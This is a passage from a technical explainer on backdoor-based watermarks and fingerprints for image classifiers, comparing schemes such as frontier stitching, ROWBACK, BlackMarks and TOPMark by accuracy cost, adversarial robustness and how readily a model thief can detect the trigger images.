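The step size ε has to produce enough images that fool the network (true adversaries) and enough that do not (false adversaries). On MNIST, the default ε of 0.25 fooled a small convolutional network on 89% of the test digits, leaving about one in nine as possible false adversaries. Le Merrer and colleagues embedded trigger sets of 20 and 100 images by fine-tuning at a tenth of the original learning rate. They kept only the sets that the network learned within 100 passes, or 1,000 for a recurrent network, so their results exclude the sets that were hardest to embed.

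The true adversaries create the watermark, since they are the only triggers that the marked network and its original classify differently. The false adversaries limit how far the boundary moves. In the three-value example, suppose that the perturbed automobile with a score of −0.1 is a true adversary and that a perturbed truck with a score of −0.15 is a false one. The owner can correct the automobile by adding a constant greater than 0.1 to every score, but if the constant exceeds 0.15, the truck is misclassified as an automobile. The boundary therefore has to lie between the two images, which is where the name "stitching" comes from. This limit matters because the algorithm fine-tunes on the triggers alone, without any ordinary images to keep the boundary in place.

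The same example shows why points near a boundary should disturb the model little. Adding 0.11 to every score changes the answer only for images that scored between −0.11 and 0, and few clear photographs lie so close to the boundary. To relabel a typical truck with a score of −5, the owner would have to add more than 5, and many other trucks would then be classified as automobiles. A neural network can bend its boundary locally instead of moving all of it, but reaching a distant point still takes a larger bend. The correct labels should also help, because whatever the network generalises from them is more likely to be right.

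In practice, the triggers may not be very close to the boundary, because the method takes one step of fixed length and doesn't stop when the image crosses it. A step of 0.25 is large, and Le Merrer and colleagues recommend large steps because small ones caused false alarms. Small steps should disturb the classifier less, though, so an owner has to compromise. The accuracy losses the researchers measured on MNIST were still small.

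Le Merrer and colleagues expect the scheme to keep working despite later defences against adversarial examples, because a classifier always has boundaries between its classes and an owner will always find some way to cross them.

### ROWBACK: wrong labels and layer-by-layer training

Because frontier stitching uses true labels, an unrelated classifier that is robust to the perturbations will also give the trigger images their expected labels. ROWBACK, which Nandish Chattopadhyay and Anupam Chattopadhyay presented in 2021, avoids this by giving the perturbed images wrong labels. A patent application, *Methods and Systems for Watermarking Neural Networks* (2023), describes what appears to be the same scheme.

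The owner takes equal numbers of training photographs from each class, perturbs them with the fast gradient sign method and records the network's prediction for each perturbed image. The owner then assigns each trigger a random label that is neither its true class nor the predicted class. With ten classes, if the network classifies a perturbed automobile as "truck", the owner picks one of the other eight labels, such as "frog".

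An unmarked classifier will probably either label this picture "automobile" despite the perturbation or be fooled by it as the original was. Goodfellow and colleagues note that one adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures or training data. Neither likely label is "frog", so a match is better evidence of copying than in frontier stitching.

However, the reasoning about nearby boundaries no longer applies, because the perturbed automobile may be close to the region for trucks, but nothing brings it close to the region for frogs. Frontier stitching trains the network to correct its mistake, while ROWBACK trains it to memorise a different wrong label.

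ROWBACK also changes how the owner embeds the triggers. The patent application states that backdoors tend to sit in a network's densely connected layers, usually the last ones, so that a thief can remove them by retraining only those layers. The owner therefore trains one layer at a time on the triggers and keeps the others fixed, starting with the densely connected layers and working back through the convolutional ones. The owner repeats this until the trigger accuracy stops rising or the clean accuracy begins to fall.

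This procedure trains every layer, but it may not spread the watermark evenly across them. Once the layers trained first have learned the triggers, little error remains for the others to correct.

In the patent application's test with 100 triggers and an ε of 0.04, a CIFAR-10 network learned all the triggers, and its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.2%. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, a later paper whose authors include both of ROWBACK's, reported worse results with 200 gradient-sign triggers that had several different labels. ROWBACK's training reached a trigger accuracy of only 74.5% and a clean accuracy of 85.20%, while ordinary training on triggers and task images together reached 100% and 88.06%. The network could evidently learn these triggers, so ROWBACK's layer-by-layer training probably caused the lower trigger accuracy. When all the triggers shared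 one label, ROWBACK's training also reached 100% trigger accuracy.

### BlackMarks: a message in the answers

Frontier stitching and ROWBACK can show only that a watermark is present. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) encodes a string of bits, such as the owner's signature, in the model's answers to the trigger images.

The owner decides which classes stand for 0 and which for 1 by averaging the network's outputs for each class over some training images, then using a clustering algorithm to split the averages into two groups by similarity. For CIFAR-10, for example, the animals might stand for 0 and the vehicles for 1.

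Each bit of the signature needs one trigger. For a 1, the owner might take a photograph of an automobile and perturb it until the network classifies it as "frog", which belongs to the opposite group. The perturbation is targeted, meaning it is designed to produce a particular wrong class, and the owner computes it in many small steps. The trigger keeps the label "automobile". If a suspect model classifies the trigger as any vehicle, the owner reads a 1.

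Chen and colleagues allow each pixel to change by up to half the brightness range, so the changes are more visible than those usually associated with adversarial examples. They point out that the images only have to identify the model, not deceive a person.

The owner then fine-tunes the network on triggers and training images together, using the loss

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, H(b, b')$$

Here b is the signature, b′ is the string read from the network's predictions, and H is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. The added term penalises a prediction from the wrong group more than a wrong prediction from the right group, because only the group affects the message.

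Unmarked networks will also give the right bit for some perturbed images. The owner therefore makes ten times as many triggers as needed and prepares three more unmarked networks by fine-tuning the original. The owner then picks the final triggers at random from those that the marked network classifies correctly and all four unmarked networks get wrong.

The ownership claim requires the signature to be returned without error, so a thief who changes one bit defeats it. Relaxing this rule would be risky because unmarked networks can come close to a perfect signature. Chen and colleagues queried six unmarked networks for each dataset. None returned a perfect signature, but two MNIST networks got 19 of 20 bits right, and one ImageNet network got 49 of 50. If each bit were a coin toss, getting 49 or more of 50 right would be practically impossible.

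The true labels probably explain these near misses. An unmarked network that resists the perturbation and recognises the automobile gives the right bit. The owner's filter would not catch this reliably, because its four unmarked networks are all closely related, while the ImageNet network that came within one bit had a different architecture.

Training on correctly labelled triggers also made the watermarked networks somewhat more resistant to adversarial attacks. When Chen and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with the method they use to make triggers, its accuracy was 59% before watermarking and 77% afterwards. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the same attack rose only from 54% to 57%.

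### Diffusion-generated triggers with correct labels

*Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) also uses correct labels, but it generates new pictures instead of perturbing existing photographs. The paper argues that any watermark based on wrong labels teaches the network a shortcut that outsiders can exploit to fool it.

They tested this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by searching for a single alteration of at most 200 pixels that would make a network misclassify as many images as possible. The alteration worked on 2.4% of images for an unmarked network, 83% for one with Jia and colleagues' entangled watermark and 67% for one with Lv and colleagues' composite triggers. It worked on only 12% for a scheme that uses randomly mislabelled images, but that scheme also trains the network against adversarial perturbations. Wrong labels seem to create a risk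 that varies by scheme.

Zhu and colleagues want triggers that have a clear correct label, look like task data and are still hard to classify. They use unrestricted adversarial examples, which are images that a person recognises but the classifier gets wrong, and which need not be close to an existing photograph.

The owner makes these trigger images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. The owner asks for a class c, such as "automobile", and steers the process at three stages towards pictures that the classifier f mislabels.

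The first is the starting noise. Calculating how each number in the noise affects the finished picture requires following the gradient back through every denoising step, which takes too much computation. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat that effect as a constant. They calculate which changes to the finished picture would raise the classifier's loss and apply those changes to the starting noise. This mainly alters the picture's composition and the shapes of objects.

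The owner also intervenes during denoising. At each step τ, the owner adjusts the unfinished picture x_τ according to

$$x_\tau \leftarrow x_\tau + \xi\,\nabla_{x_\tau} L\big(f(x_\tau), c\big)$$

where ξ sets the strength. This resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it uses the gradient's size as well as its sign and spreads the change over the whole process. Early steps affect the overall picture and later ones affect texture. Finally, the owner edits the finished picture with further gradient steps, each followed by a denoising step that keeps it realistic.

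The owner then trains the classifier to label these pictures correctly. Zhu and colleagues call this knowledge injection, as opposed to memorising errors. In the Imagenette test, the 200-pixel alteration fooled their marked network on 2.5% of images, about the same rate as for the unmarked one. A second attack, which chose up to 50 pixels separately for each image, had a success rate of 21% against the marked network and 32% against the unmarked one.

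The labels are correct only if the diffusion model generates what the owner asked for. Steering an image away from what the classifier recognises as an automobile could also make it a poor image of an automobile. Zhu and colleagues rely on the diffusion model to prevent this and select the images partly for quality.

Because the triggers have correct labels, an unrelated classifier might again pass the ownership test by being more accurate. Zhu and colleagues address this with a control set of generated pictures, equal in number to the triggers, that the marked network still gets wrong. A network's score is its accuracy on the triggers minus its accuracy on the control set. An unrelated classifier, whether strong or weak, should do about equally well on both sets and so score near zero. On three datasets, unmarked networks scored −1%, 0.2% and 0%. A thief who improved a stolen network might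 lower its score by raising its accuracy on the control set, even if the network still labelled every trigger correctly.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner can also use adversarial examples without training the network on them. A fingerprint is a set of these images together with the labels that the unchanged network already gives them. *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find the smallest change that makes the network mislabel a photograph and record the resulting image and label. The owner later sends the images to a suspect model and counts matching labels, as with a watermark.

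*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) makes the same distinction between watermarking and fingerprinting, but describes watermarking as deliberately training a model to misclassify adversarial examples. That description fits ROWBACK but not frontier stitching, which trains the model to classify them correctly. Frontier stitching's false adversaries are close to a fingerprint, because the original network already assigns them the recorded labels.

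Fingerprinting does not reduce accuracy on clean images, and an owner can apply it to a model already in use. But the owner can only use differences that already exist between models. *IPGuard* (2019) uses points near the decision boundary because the boundary's position varies from model to model. Fine-tuning or pruning can shift the boundary past such a point and change the model's prediction. Points farther from the boundary are more likely to keep their labels, but unrelated models are also more likely to give them the same labels.

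Geng and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by placing each image near where all the class boundaries meet. They adjust the image until the network gives one chosen class a probability somewhat above 1/C, where C is the number of classes, and divides the rest equally among the others. With ten classes, the chosen one might receive 40% and each of the others about 6.7%. An image beside a single boundary might have 51% for one class and 49% for another, so a much smaller shift would change the predicted class. They then test the images on modified copies of the network and on independently trained networks, and keep those that best distinguish the copies from the independent networks.

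A fingerprint alone does not show who owned the model first, because anyone with a copy can search for adversarial examples and record the model's answers, much as in an ambiguity attack. The owner therefore needs the same kind of dated commitment as for a watermark.

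## What does each kind cost the classifier in accuracy?

Researchers usually measure how much a watermark lowers accuracy by training a network with and without it and comparing the accuracy on clean test images. The two accuracies are often very close. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test photographs, so a difference of 0.1 percentage points means ten more or ten fewer photographs classified correctly.

### Eleven schemes on five datasets

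Lee and colleagues published the broadest comparison in 2021. They trained 55 networks, one for each combination of eleven schemes and five datasets. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. For nine of the schemes, they used the small LeNet-5 on MNIST, EfficientNetV2-S on TinyImageNet and a 56-layer ResNet on the other three datasets. For the entangled scheme and the passport scheme, which combines abstract triggers with secret inputs to the network's layers, they used ResNet-18 on every dataset because they ran the original code.

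The table gives the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an unmarked network.

| Scheme | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art | 0.0 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Unrelated | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Content | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Noise | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Hidden signature (Guo and Potkonjak) | −0.1 | +1.5 | −0.6 | −1.5 | −3.9 |
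| Relabelled training images (Namba and Sakuma) | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Encoder | −0.1 | −1.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Frontier stitching | +0.2 | +2.2 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| DeepSigns | 0.0 | +0.8 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −0.7 |
| Passport | −0.2 | +1.0 | −2.7 | −4.9 | −3.1 |
| Entangled | +0.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 | +6.3 | +3.8 |

On CIFAR-10, networks marked with content, noise, unrelated or abstract triggers all had accuracy within 0.25 percentage points of the unmarked network's. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points with relabelled training images and by 1.2 points with frontier stitching. Each figure comes from a single network, and retraining from a different random start can easily change accuracy by a few tenths of a point, so most of these differences are too small to rank the schemes.

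The ranking sometimes reverses on the other datasets. Frontier stitching was among the schemes that lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it had the largest gain on traffic signs. The hidden signature gained 1.5 points on traffic signs and lost 3.9 on TinyImageNet. Frontier stitching, the hidden signature and DeepSigns all gained accuracy on traffic signs. All three add their triggers by continuing to train a finished network, so the extra training may explain these gains better than the triggers do. Abstract art had the steadiest results, never changing accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

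The large accuracy gains for the entangled scheme are misleading. Its CIFAR-10 network reached 93.1%, but the unmarked baseline reached only 90.0%, which is low for a ResNet-18. The marked network also gave the target label for just 15.5% of its triggers, which Lee and colleagues consider too low for an ownership claim. Because the network barely learned its watermark, its score is little evidence of the watermark's effect on accuracy.

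Le Merrer and colleagues measured frontier stitching's accuracy losses on MNIST more carefully, averaging 30 markings per network. A fully connected network with an accuracy of 98.4% lost 0.4 percentage points with 20 triggers and 0.8 with 100. The larger loss increased its error rate by half, from 1.6% to 2.4%. A recurrent network lost almost nothing, and a convolutional network lost between 0.14 and 0.23 points with 20 triggers, depending on how the researchers measured perturbation size. They also varied the step size from 0.025 to 0.5, and larger steps did not clearly reduce accuracy more. An owner can therefore probably use the large steps that prevent false alarms without losing much accuracy.

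### Images or training method?

The eleven schemes differ in both their training methods and their images, so the two effects cannot be separated in the table. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* comes closer to separating them because it combines four kinds of trigger with five ways of embedding them. The triggers were noisy photographs, photographs with text, house numbers from another dataset and gradient-sign perturbations, with 200 images in each set. An unmarked ResNet-18 trained on the same reduced share of CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 87.86%.

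With one shared target label, the results were as follows:

| Training method | Noise | Text | Unrelated | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 87.49% | 87.80% | 87.54% | 87.45% |
| Training against harmful weight changes | 87.61% | 88.00% | 87.85% | 87.61% |
| Averaging over randomly altered weights | 86.49% | 87.19% | 87.40% | 86.62% |
| ROWBACK, layer by layer | 85.39% | 85.38% | 85.56% | 85.30% |
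| Entanglement | 82.31% | 82.10% | 82.11% | 82.08% |

Accuracy varies by less than one point between trigger images in the same row, but by more than five points between training methods in the same column. All these networks gave the target label for every trigger, so the methods that lost less accuracy did not do so by embedding a weaker watermark.

A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, scored higher with the same triggers than without them. Unmarked, it scored 77.06%. With ordinary joint training, it scored between 78.36% and 80.19% for all four kinds of image, with one target label or several. The unmarked transformer was weak, and small changes in training may have helped it, so these results don't establish that watermarks improve transformers.

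### Larger losses in newer experiments

In their 2026 revision, Hu and colleagues averaged 20 runs per scheme. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a pretrained ResNet-34 for Caltech-101, a set of larger photographs of 101 kinds of object. The changes are again in percentage points.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked accuracy | 94.6% | 75.6% | 96.2% |
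| Logos (Zhang and colleagues) | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Abstract art (Adi and colleagues) | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Class-feature watermark | −0.9 | −2.2 | −4.4 |
| Entangled | −3.1 | −6.4 | −14.2 |
| MEA-Defender | −17.7 | −15.7 | not tested |

The logos and abstract images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point, which is small but slightly more than in the 2021 comparison. The schemes that tie the watermark to the task reduced accuracy much more. A CIFAR-10 classifier watermarked with MEA-Defender, which builds its triggers from photographs of two classes, misclassified almost a quarter of ordinary images.

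Other researchers found smaller drops in accuracy for the same schemes. Zhu and colleagues measured 85.0% for MEA-Defender on CIFAR-10, about nine points below the accuracy of their own scheme. On CIFAR-100 they measured 59.1%, close to the 59.9% that Hu and colleagues found. Their entangled CIFAR-10 network scored 93.3% and gave the target label for 99.8% of triggers. Estimates of the drop from entanglement on CIFAR-10 therefore range from under one point to almost six, even among networks that learned the watermark well. Differences in the strength of the extra loss terms and the length of training are likely reasons for this range, so an owner would have to measure the drop on their own network.

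Zhu and colleagues also measured accuracy on the training images. An ordinary ResNet-18 learns nearly all of CIFAR-10's training labels, but the MEA-Defender network got only 95.3% of them right. A network watermarked with Kim and colleagues' scheme, which enlarges the margin around randomly mislabelled triggers, got 88.5%. Both networks had therefore become worse at fitting their training images as well as at classifying new ones.

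### One wrong label or many

In Hu and colleagues' experiment with 250 rotated photographs from one CIFAR-10 class, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the choice of labels. The unmarked network was 93.8% accurate, and the results are averages of three runs.

| Labels | Clean accuracy | Loss | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wrong label | 82.5% | 11.3 points | 95.5% |
| Random labels | 91.6% | 2.3 points | 92.3% |

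Misclassifying the whole source class would have lowered accuracy by only about 9.4 points, so the fixed label probably caused errors in other classes too. Rotation does little to distinguish triggers from ordinary images, so the network can easily apply the wrong label to clean photographs.

Giving every trigger the same label sometimes lowers accuracy much less. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, 200 triggers all labeled "airplane" lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point with ordinary joint training. Those triggers came from photographs chosen at random across the classes, or from another dataset, and most carried a mark or perturbation that set them apart. Larger losses seem to occur when similar pictures from one class share a wrong label and little else distinguishes them from clean images.

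Overall accuracy can also hide such damage. Zhu and colleagues built a deliberately crude watermark for CIFAR-100 by labelling unaltered photographs of one class as another. When they trained on these triggers after every ordinary batch, the network could assign the whole source class to the target class. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1%, because the source class made up a hundredth of the test set. Training on the triggers less often prevented this but weakened the watermark in copies of the model. An owner who cares about every class needs to check the accuracy of each one separately.

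### Is there room for a watermark in a label?

Hu and colleagues explain these losses with their capacity bound. It follows from splitting the information that the returned label Ŷ carries about the true class Y and the target label Y_w:

$$I(\hat Y; Y) + I(\hat Y; Y_w \mid Y) = I(\hat Y; Y, Y_w) \le \log C$$

A label chosen from C classes carries at most log C of information, which gives the limit on the right. Subtracting the task information from both sides shows that, once the true class is known, the watermark information in a label is at most log C minus the task information.

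With ten classes, a label can carry at most log C = 3.32 bits. If the classes are equally common and a classifier is right 94.6% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, its label carries 2.85 bits about the true class. That leaves room for at most 0.47 bits of watermark. On triggers with random target labels, a well-marked network returns the target label whatever the picture shows, so the label carries 3.32 bits about the watermark and none about the true class.

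Both descriptions can be true of the same network. A classifier could compare each query with 250 stored triggers, return the target label for an exact match, and otherwise answer as before. It would satisfy the bound on the triggers and lose no accuracy on clean images. Even if accuracy were measured on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, with the triggers among them, 250 wrong answers would lower it by only half a percentage point. So with few triggers, the bound does not imply any loss on clean images, though it would if the owner wanted ordinary answers to carry the watermark too.

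The bound also explains the measured losses poorly. Namba and Sakuma's triggers are unaltered task photographs with random wrong labels, so each trigger's true class competes directly with its target label. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the marked networks returned the target label for all of these triggers, yet lost at most 0.8 points of accuracy. On the same assumptions as before, a CIFAR-100 classifier with 75.6% accuracy leaves about 2.4 bits of room in each label, five times as much as on CIFAR-10. Entanglement and abstract art nevertheless lowered accuracy about twice as much on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

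What the bound leaves out is the number of triggers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Information Capacity of Neural Network Watermarks*, define capacity for the whole trigger set. In a classifier with eight classes, each trigger's label can encode three bits, so 100 triggers can hold a message of 300 bits. The capacity is the part of the message that remains readable after the worst attack a thief can make without losing more than a chosen amount of accuracy. If that attack flips a share ε of the L bits, the capacity is at most

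$$L\,\big(1 - H(\varepsilon)\big), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

With 10% of the bits flipped, a 300-bit message has a capacity of at most 159 bits.

Li, Zhao and colleagues assume that longer messages reduce accuracy more, and they advise the owner to use the shortest one that is safe. For example, if an owner doesn't care about copies that are more than five points less accurate than the unmarked model, and the watermark lowers accuracy by one point, then erasing it must lower accuracy by at least four more. Frontier stitching's results on MNIST fit the assumption that accuracy falls with length, since using five times as many triggers doubled the accuracy loss in the fully connected network.

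### Reading the probabilities below the top label

Hu and colleagues propose a remedy, TOPMark, that leaves the predicted label unchanged and puts the watermark in the probabilities of the other classes. Many services return the k most likely classes with their probabilities, and this list can carry more information than a single label.

The owner alters some task images, for example by rotating them, and assigns each a bit, 0 or 1. A hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and a secret key divides the classes into two groups, one for each bit. To recover a trigger's bit, the owner ignores the main prediction, averages the remaining probabilities in each group, and takes the bit of the group with the higher average. During training, an added loss term pushes the averages toward the assigned bit.

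Suppose a rotated car gets probabilities of 90% for "automobile", 6% for "truck" and 2% for "ship". If "truck" belongs to group 0 and "ship" to group 1, the image encodes a 0. To encode a 1 instead, the owner can train the network to rank "ship" above "truck", which leaves "automobile" as the top label.

TOPMark did not measurably reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and it reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 points on six datasets of images, text and shopping records. These results come from a version that used all the probabilities except the top three. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 and a text dataset, Hu and colleagues included the top three and varied the number of probabilities used (k). Three probabilities were enough for robust verification, and accuracy stayed close to that of unmarked models.

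This success doesn't confirm that a shortage of room caused the earlier losses. TOPMark also never requires the network to give a wrong label, so the network has no wrong rule to generalise, and that alone could explain the small loss of accuracy. But each trigger is weaker evidence, because an unmarked model matches a bit about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for a random label over ten classes. The owner also can't read the bits if a thief's service returns only the top label.

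### Greater vulnerability to adversarial examples

A watermarked classifier can keep its clean accuracy and still become easier to fool. In the Imagenette tests by Zhu and colleagues, every scheme that used wrong labels made the network easier to fool. The attacks either applied one alteration of up to 200 pixels (less than 0.5% of the picture) to all images or altered each image separately by up to 50 pixels (less than 0.1%).

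| Scheme | Clean accuracy | Fooled by one shared alteration | Fooled by separate alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Entangled | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Pattern, with randomly altered weights in training | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Kim and colleagues' mislabelled images | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| Diffusion-generated, correct labels | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

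The pattern scheme lost barely one point of clean accuracy, but the shared alteration fooled it about 30 times as often as the unmarked network. This is probably because watermark training makes the network change its answer when an image contains a small mark, and the attack finds an alteration that has the same effect without having to match the owner's exact pattern. When Zhu and colleagues aimed the attack from the watermark's source class to its target class, it succeeded on 81% of images for the entangled network, 75% for the pattern scheme and 8% for the unmarked one. Untargeted attacks also tended to push images into the entangled watermark's target class.

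An attacker may not need the network's weights to find image alterations that fool it. Zhu and colleagues trained a copy on the outputs of a network watermarked with MEA-Defender, then used the copy to search for such alterations. The alterations they found fooled the original network 48% of the time, compared with 16% for alterations found on an ordinary network.

Kim and colleagues' scheme looks safer in the table partly because it trains the network to resist perturbations of its triggers. When Zhu and colleagues trained both a network watermarked this way and an unmarked one to resist perturbations of all the data, the unmarked network was consistently more robust. They also used the mislabelled triggers to calculate an alteration that fooled the watermarked network far more often than random noise did. That calculation requires the trigger images, which an outsider normally lacks.

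There is a theoretical reason to expect some harm from memorised wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, consider m training images, of which a random share η have wrong labels, and any classifier that fits them all. Take a region that contains a share μ of all images, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. They prove for two classes that if

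$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, a change no larger than ρ is enough to make the classifier mislabel at least μ/4 of all images. The idea is that with enough wrong labels, many ordinary images have a mislabelled neighbour close by.

Zhu and colleagues cite this work as showing that memorising any noisy data undermines robustness. That claim is too strong for a small trigger set. The expected number of wrong labels is mη. If it is 100, the chance of failure is 5% and the region includes every image, the condition holds only if N is at most 2, so all the images would have to fit into two balls, each no wider than the permitted change. For MNIST and a ρ of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem could require more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. They also construct a case in which a classifier memorises an enormous number of wrong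 labels and remains robust on nearly all inputs.

Real networks do worse than the theorem requires. In earlier experiments on datasets of ordinary size, adversarial errors rose quickly with label noise, which Paleka and Sanyal attribute partly to the kinds of function that networks tend to learn. Those experiments mislabelled a much larger share of the data than a typical trigger set does, and the attacks on Imagenette did not include abstract art, so the effect of a hundred randomly labelled abstract images on adversarial robustness is still uncertain. Perturbed images with their true labels can improve robustness, as BlackMarks did for an MNIST network.

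## Can a thief detect the triggers?

In an evasion attack, a thief screens queries to the stolen classifier for triggers. A thief who has the weights can also search the network for a mark that changes its answers, without waiting for the owner to send a query.

### Screening queries with autoencoders

An autoencoder is best at rebuilding images like those in its training data, so an image that it rebuilds badly is suspicious. Lee and colleagues used this idea against the networks from their accuracy comparison. They gave the thief half of the test images and trained a separate autoencoder for each class.

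For each query, the thief gets a label from the stolen classifier and rebuilds the image with the autoencoder for that class. The thief then compares the image with its rebuilt version using three measures: the sum of absolute differences, the Euclidean distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares distributions. The filter flags the query if any measure reaches its threshold. Lee and colleagues set the thresholds so that the filter flagged at most 0.1% of the images used to train the autoencoders.

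The table gives the filter's accuracy, in per cent, on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary images, so 50% is chance.

| Trigger | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier stitching (adversarial) | 99.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| DeepSigns (random images) | 100 | 97.0 | 100 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Noise | 98.4 | 97.8 | 99.6 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
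| Content | 98.3 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 89.2 | 79.6 |
| Hidden signature | 98.3 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| Encoder (blind watermark) | 94.8 | 85.6 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 79.4 |
| Relabelled training images | 62.5 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 55.5 |
| Abstract art | 99.5 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 81.0 | 60.0 |
| Unrelated | 98.3 | 97.9 | 49.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 |

A filter that flags nothing scores 50%, so these percentages are easy to misread. If a filter almost never flags ordinary images, an accuracy of 78% means it catches only 56% of the triggers. The thief answers the flagged triggers at random, and with ten classes a tenth of those answers match the target label by chance. Out of 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, the owner would still see about 50 matches if the triggers are relabelled training images, 69 if they are abstract art, 29 with the blind watermark and 21 with the hidden signature.

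All of these exceed the 16 matches that the binomial test requires at a 5% false-alarm rate. Content, noise, adversarial and DeepSigns triggers would fall below it, with 10 to 13 matches. Lee and colleagues count the attack as successful at an accuracy of 85% or more, which it reached on 38 of the 55 networks. At exactly 85%, however, the owner would still see about 37 matches. The result depends on the owner's threshold. For other attacks, Lee and colleagues assume that an owner needs a trigger accuracy of 80%, and even the abstract images would fail by that standard.

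### Why foreign images passed and small perturbations did not

On CIFAR-10, the filter missed the unrelated images but detected every adversarially perturbed image, even though a perturbed car still looks like a car. Lee and colleagues took the method from MagNet, a defence designed to detect adversarial examples, so it would be expected to detect these triggers.

The autoencoder probably responds more to fine texture than to subject. It can often rebuild a picture of an unfamiliar subject if the picture is made up of smooth areas and edges like those in its training photographs. Changes that vary from one pixel to the next are hard to compress, so the autoencoder tends to smooth them away. If a perturbation shifts each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by 0.04 and the autoencoder removes it completely, the absolute differences add up to about 123.

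Whether the filter detected foreign images depended on the dataset. On MNIST, it detected abstract and unrelated images as reliably as noise. MNIST contains only pale strokes on a black background, so autoencoders trained on it probably reconstruct most other pictures badly.

The TinyImageNet results are a poor guide to what a well-equipped thief could do, because each autoencoder had only about 25 training images. An accuracy of 39.4% means the filter flagged ordinary images more often than triggers. It must have flagged at least 21% of the ordinary images in that test, and a service that gave random answers to so many ordinary queries would be little use.

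Relabelled training images resisted detection best overall, which Lee and colleagues attribute to their coming from the same distribution as the normal data. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 78%, though it should have been close to 50% if only the images mattered. The target label probably explains the difference. When the marked classifier labels a photograph of a dog "cat", the filter rebuilds it with the autoencoder for cats, which was trained without dogs. The filter may flag the classifier's ordinary mistakes for the same reason, but replacing a wrong label with a random one does the customer little harm.

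### Detectors trained on sample triggers

A thief who knows how the owner makes triggers can produce some and train a detector on them. Li, Hu and colleagues tested their blind watermark this way. They gave the thief 10% of the training images and an equal number of triggers, and measured each detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random trigger as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. A small three-layer detector had an AUC of 0.5 on the blind watermark, which is no better than chance, and above 0.94 on earlier kinds of trigger. A stronger detector built on ResNet-18 reached 0.65 on the blind watermark and 0.98 on the earlier kinds.

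Li, Hu and colleagues concluded that their triggers were close to undetectable, but Lee and colleagues' filter scored 89.4% on CIFAR-10 without having seen any triggers beforehand. Treated as a yes-or-no detector, the filter has an AUC of about 0.89. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to a naive attack in the original test. Much of it may also come from the labels, since Li, Hu and colleagues' detectors used only the image. The filter scored 78% on unaltered photographs with wrong labels, so the encoder's faint changes may account for only the remaining 11 points.

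Li, Wang and Zhu, in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack Against Backdoor-Based Deep Neural Network Watermarks*, argue that owners cannot keep the method secret. To check a claim, a third party has to know how the owner turns a key into triggers, and a thief can use the same procedure to make training examples. They score a scheme by its resistance to the best available detector:

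$$2\,\big(1-\mathrm{AUC}\big)$$

A score of 1 means no detector beats chance, and a score of 0 means a detector separates triggers from ordinary images perfectly. The blind watermark's AUC of 0.65 corresponds to a score of 0.7.

Li, Wang and Zhu tested four simple classifiers at detecting triggers with Gaussian noise, stamps, pixel values outside the normal range, and faint hidden messages. Detection improved as the thief obtained more examples, and a small neural network was enough to block the owner's queries.

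Their remedy is to use unaltered training photographs and derive each label from a hash of the owner's key and the image. None of the classifiers could distinguish these photographs from ordinary queries. With 100 such triggers, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.49%, compared with 92.40% to 92.47% for the other kinds. But the classifiers ignored the label that the stolen network returned, so a filter like Lee and colleagues' would probably catch some of the triggers. If it caught about half, as it did with similar triggers, the owner would still have the 16 matches needed.

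### Newer triggers and altered queries

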